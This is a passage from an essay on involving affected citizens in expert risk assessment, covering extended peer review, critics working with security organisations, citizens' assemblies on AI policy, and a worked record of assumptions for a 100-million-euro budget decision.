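The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argued in 1993 that ordinary peer review is not enough when the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, the stakes are high and the decision is urgent. They proposed extended peer review, in which people affected by a decision join scientists in judging the quality of the evidence. These reviewers can contribute local knowledge or documents that the scientists have not seen. As reviewers, the Cumbrian sheep farmers could have corrected the official advice after Chernobyl. The procedure produces a better-tested assessment, and officials still make the decision.

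A procedure open to the farmers is also open to people like the nun who misread the dates on the Ghouta videos. This is tolerable if reviewers must answer objections, because mistakes like hers are easy to expose.

Secrecy limits how far the public can check an expert risk assessment. A hospital manager can check an assumption about backup generators, but the government will not show her its intelligence on a group that is trying to buy a pathogen. The government could publish its estimates of how many people a release would kill, and let a few outsiders with security clearance review its estimate of how likely a release is. This is better than keeping everything secret, but the likelihood is the most doubtful figure and would have the fewest reviewers.

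In a 2003 article, Sheila Jasanoff described "technologies of humility", which are meant to complement predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. She thought those methods drew attention away from whatever they could not model. She suggested that governments also examine how they have framed a problem, who is vulnerable and why, who gains and who loses, and how people will learn from experience. In Britain's pandemic planning, examining the framing would have raised the question of whether the aim was to stop the disease or to cope with it. Examining vulnerability would have brought in poverty as well as age and illness.

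Jasanoff wanted citizens to help discuss the four topics, but she didn't specify who should take part or what officials must do with the answers. Civil servants could discuss all four among themselves and then carry on as before. Her proposal is therefore more useful as an agenda for a public procedure than as the procedure itself.

### Critics who work with security organisations

Evans and colleagues propose "critical collaboration", in which social scientists who study security organisations also try to change how those organisations work. They describe three of their own attempts.

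Working from outside, Dagmar Rychnovská and a co-author wrote a commentary criticizing Czech experts for treating disinformation as a war with Russia. A major newspaper rejected it. After a small online magazine published it, some prominent critics called the pair "useful idiots". They later held a public seminar, and some of their ideas spread to other commentators.

While Matthias Leese was studying software that German and Swiss police used to predict where crimes would happen, one department that was considering the software invited him to present his findings. Its senior officers questioned him and discussed the ethical issues for three hours. Leese had expected the police to be secretive. He thinks the officers listened because the software was new and they were unsure how to use it, and because they had come to trust him. The police were not obliged to act on anything he said, and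 he doesn't identify any decision they changed.

Sam Weiss Evans had more influence in iGEM, an international competition in which students engineer living organisms. In 2010 the competition had 128 teams and no systematic screening of the genetic material they used. In 2016 a team from Minnesota tried to build a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a whole wild population. Evans sat on iGEM's safety and security committee and helped write its policy on gene drives. The committee finalised the policy by February 2017, and he and his colleagues call it the first of its kind in the world. The policy was a real change, but iGEM is a small organisation that can revise its rules every year, and a defence ministry has more to lose from a failed experiment.

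Working this closely with an organisation can also lend it respectability. Evans and colleagues mention peace researchers whose knowledge of conflicts may have helped to reinforce existing power structures, with their collaboration serving as a "fig leaf". Austin, Bellanova and Kaufmann (2019), in *Doing and mediating critique*, discuss a similar problem in EU-funded security projects, where those who request ethical criticism also set its framework. A critic who is allowed to comment on how a scanner stores its data, but not on whether to buy it, can improve the scanner and still help to justify a purchase she opposes.

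Evans and colleagues would judge success by whether practitioners reflect more and discuss alternatives, even if policy stays the same. It is reasonable to value this, since people can change their minds before they change the rules. But an organisation that only wanted to look open to criticism could also meet that standard. An outsider would learn more by comparing what the organisation planned before the critics arrived with what it did afterwards.

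### Citizens' panels on AI

Developers of advanced AI have seldom been required to ask the public how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers on whether they consult the public or regulators about this, and gives at least one developer 0 percent. One way to consult the public is a citizens' assembly, in which organisers choose ordinary people partly at random, let them question experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations.

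EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that a Swiss technical university held with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 participants from this group, weighting the draw so that the panel would resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and education.

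On the first weekend, the participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, then identified eight groups of issues. On the second, they narrowed these to five and voted on the final proposals. Among other things, they asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a task force on cybercrime, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs.

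None of the 20 proposals sets an acceptable level of catastrophic risk or a point at which a company must stop developing a model. Yet 63 percent of the people who answered the questionnaire had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The participants had chosen their own issues, which kept the organisers from steering them but also let them leave out the question of how much risk to accept, which AI companies now decide for themselves. A government that wants an answer from participants has to put that question to them directly.

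The selection was careful, but only about 2.5 percent of the people invited were willing and able to come. Weighting can correct for education, but not for an interest in AI that nobody measured. In Lidén's terms, drawing names at random improves political representation without making the participants better at judging dangers. It is still much better than accepting whoever turns up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Such an audience cannot represent the public, and its median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI was 70 percent after the event.

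Organisers can also sway a properly chosen panel. In Switzerland, a professor from the AI centre gave the introductory talk. By the end, participants had a more favourable view of AI on average. One of their proposals called for lasting public funding of AI research and included the centre's university among its examples. Participants rated the university's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Their views may have changed because they learned something, but the high rating does not rule out steering, since people who had been subtly steered would also rate the university as neutral.

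A control group can show whether opinions changed because of the deliberation or because of something in the news. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss proposals in Colorado's AI law, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. This kind of comparison can't show whether the briefing was fair. To test that, organisers could give two panels different briefings, each written by people on one side of the dispute and checked for accuracy by the other.

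The same laboratory ran a larger exercise in November 2025 with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are programs that plan and act for their users. Outside organisations and academics had checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

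Neither organiser reports that anyone changed a decision as a result. The Swiss assembly's proposals are a "working basis" for further discussion. An executive at Cohere said the forum's results underlined the importance of the company's existing priorities, but the company could have said this whether or not it had listened, so the statement is not evidence that the forum influenced it.

Deliberation can change decisions when someone has to respond to it. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended replacing the constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament had already arranged for one of its committees to consider the recommendations, and in 2018 voters removed the ban in a referendum. A sponsor that wants deliberation to affect its decision can make a similar commitment by announcing beforehand which choices are open and promising to explain in writing why it rejects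 any recommendation.

A citizens' assembly that needs months to organise would have been little use in the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies should not diagnose technical incidents, because doing so requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. They can decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, then review whether officials kept within those limits. This also reduces the problem of secrecy, because people can discuss how much worse one disaster is than many small accidents without knowing how to make a pathogen. But limits set in advance may not fit a danger that nobody foresaw, so officials would need a way to depart from them and account for doing so later.

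Hélène Landemore, a political scientist, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global assembly to help set the pace of AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they compare the race between companies and countries to a stag hunt. Each hunter would rather share a stag than catch a hare alone, but will chase the hare if he expects the others to leave. In their view, companies and governments would slow down together if they trusted one another. They argue that evaluators cannot create that trust when the companies engage them and set the thresholds they apply.

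A rival government does have little reason to rely on such evaluators. But citizens would depend on technical evaluators too, since they could not inspect a model themselves. The comparison also assumes that each government prefers a shared slowdown to leading alone. If one of them would rather lead, reassuring it that the others have slowed down will only encourage it to go faster.

### What assessors should write down

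A short written record would help in all these procedures. The US Environmental Protection Agency already asks for something similar when it uses a proprietary model. According to the National Academies committee, the agency's guidance calls for public documentation of the theory behind the model and of how people checked it, with enough data, where practicable, for others to reproduce the results. A record for a political decision also needs to cover values and responsibility. In the budget case it might look like this:

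| What to state | Entry for the 100 million euros |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Only deaths count as harm. Attackers do not switch targets when defences improve. The money would halve the danger to the grid or cut the danger from the pathogen by a twentieth. |
| Range of estimates | Grid attack: 5 expected deaths a year, with no range available. Pathogen: 20 a year if one specialist is right (a chance of 1 in 1,000) and 1 a year if the other is (1 in 20,000). |
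| Values used | Every death counts equally, in a catastrophe or a small accident. Past neglect of rural districts has no weight. |
| Who decided | The agency chose the method and the harms to count. Parliament divides the money and can change the weights. Two outside reviewers saw the secret evidence. |

Assessors must be free to write "not known", unlike the British officials who had to put figures on a new disease.

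The record shows that the minister was wrong to decide the budget by the ranking alone. The two specialists disagree about which danger is bigger, but under these assumptions the money would save more lives if spent on the grid, whichever of them is right. It would save 2.5 lives a year there, compared with 1 for the pathogen if the first specialist is right and 0.05 if the second is.

A member of parliament could still prefer to spend the money on the pathogen. If she thinks a death in a catastrophe is three times as bad as any other, the pathogen scores higher on the first specialist's estimate (3 against 2.5), though not on the second's (0.15 against 2.5). She could also question the assumption that the money would cut the danger from the pathogen by a twentieth. If it would cut the danger by more than an eighth, the pathogen would score higher on the first specialist's estimate even with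 every death counted equally. A rural member could point to the line about neglect and ask parliament to vote on it.
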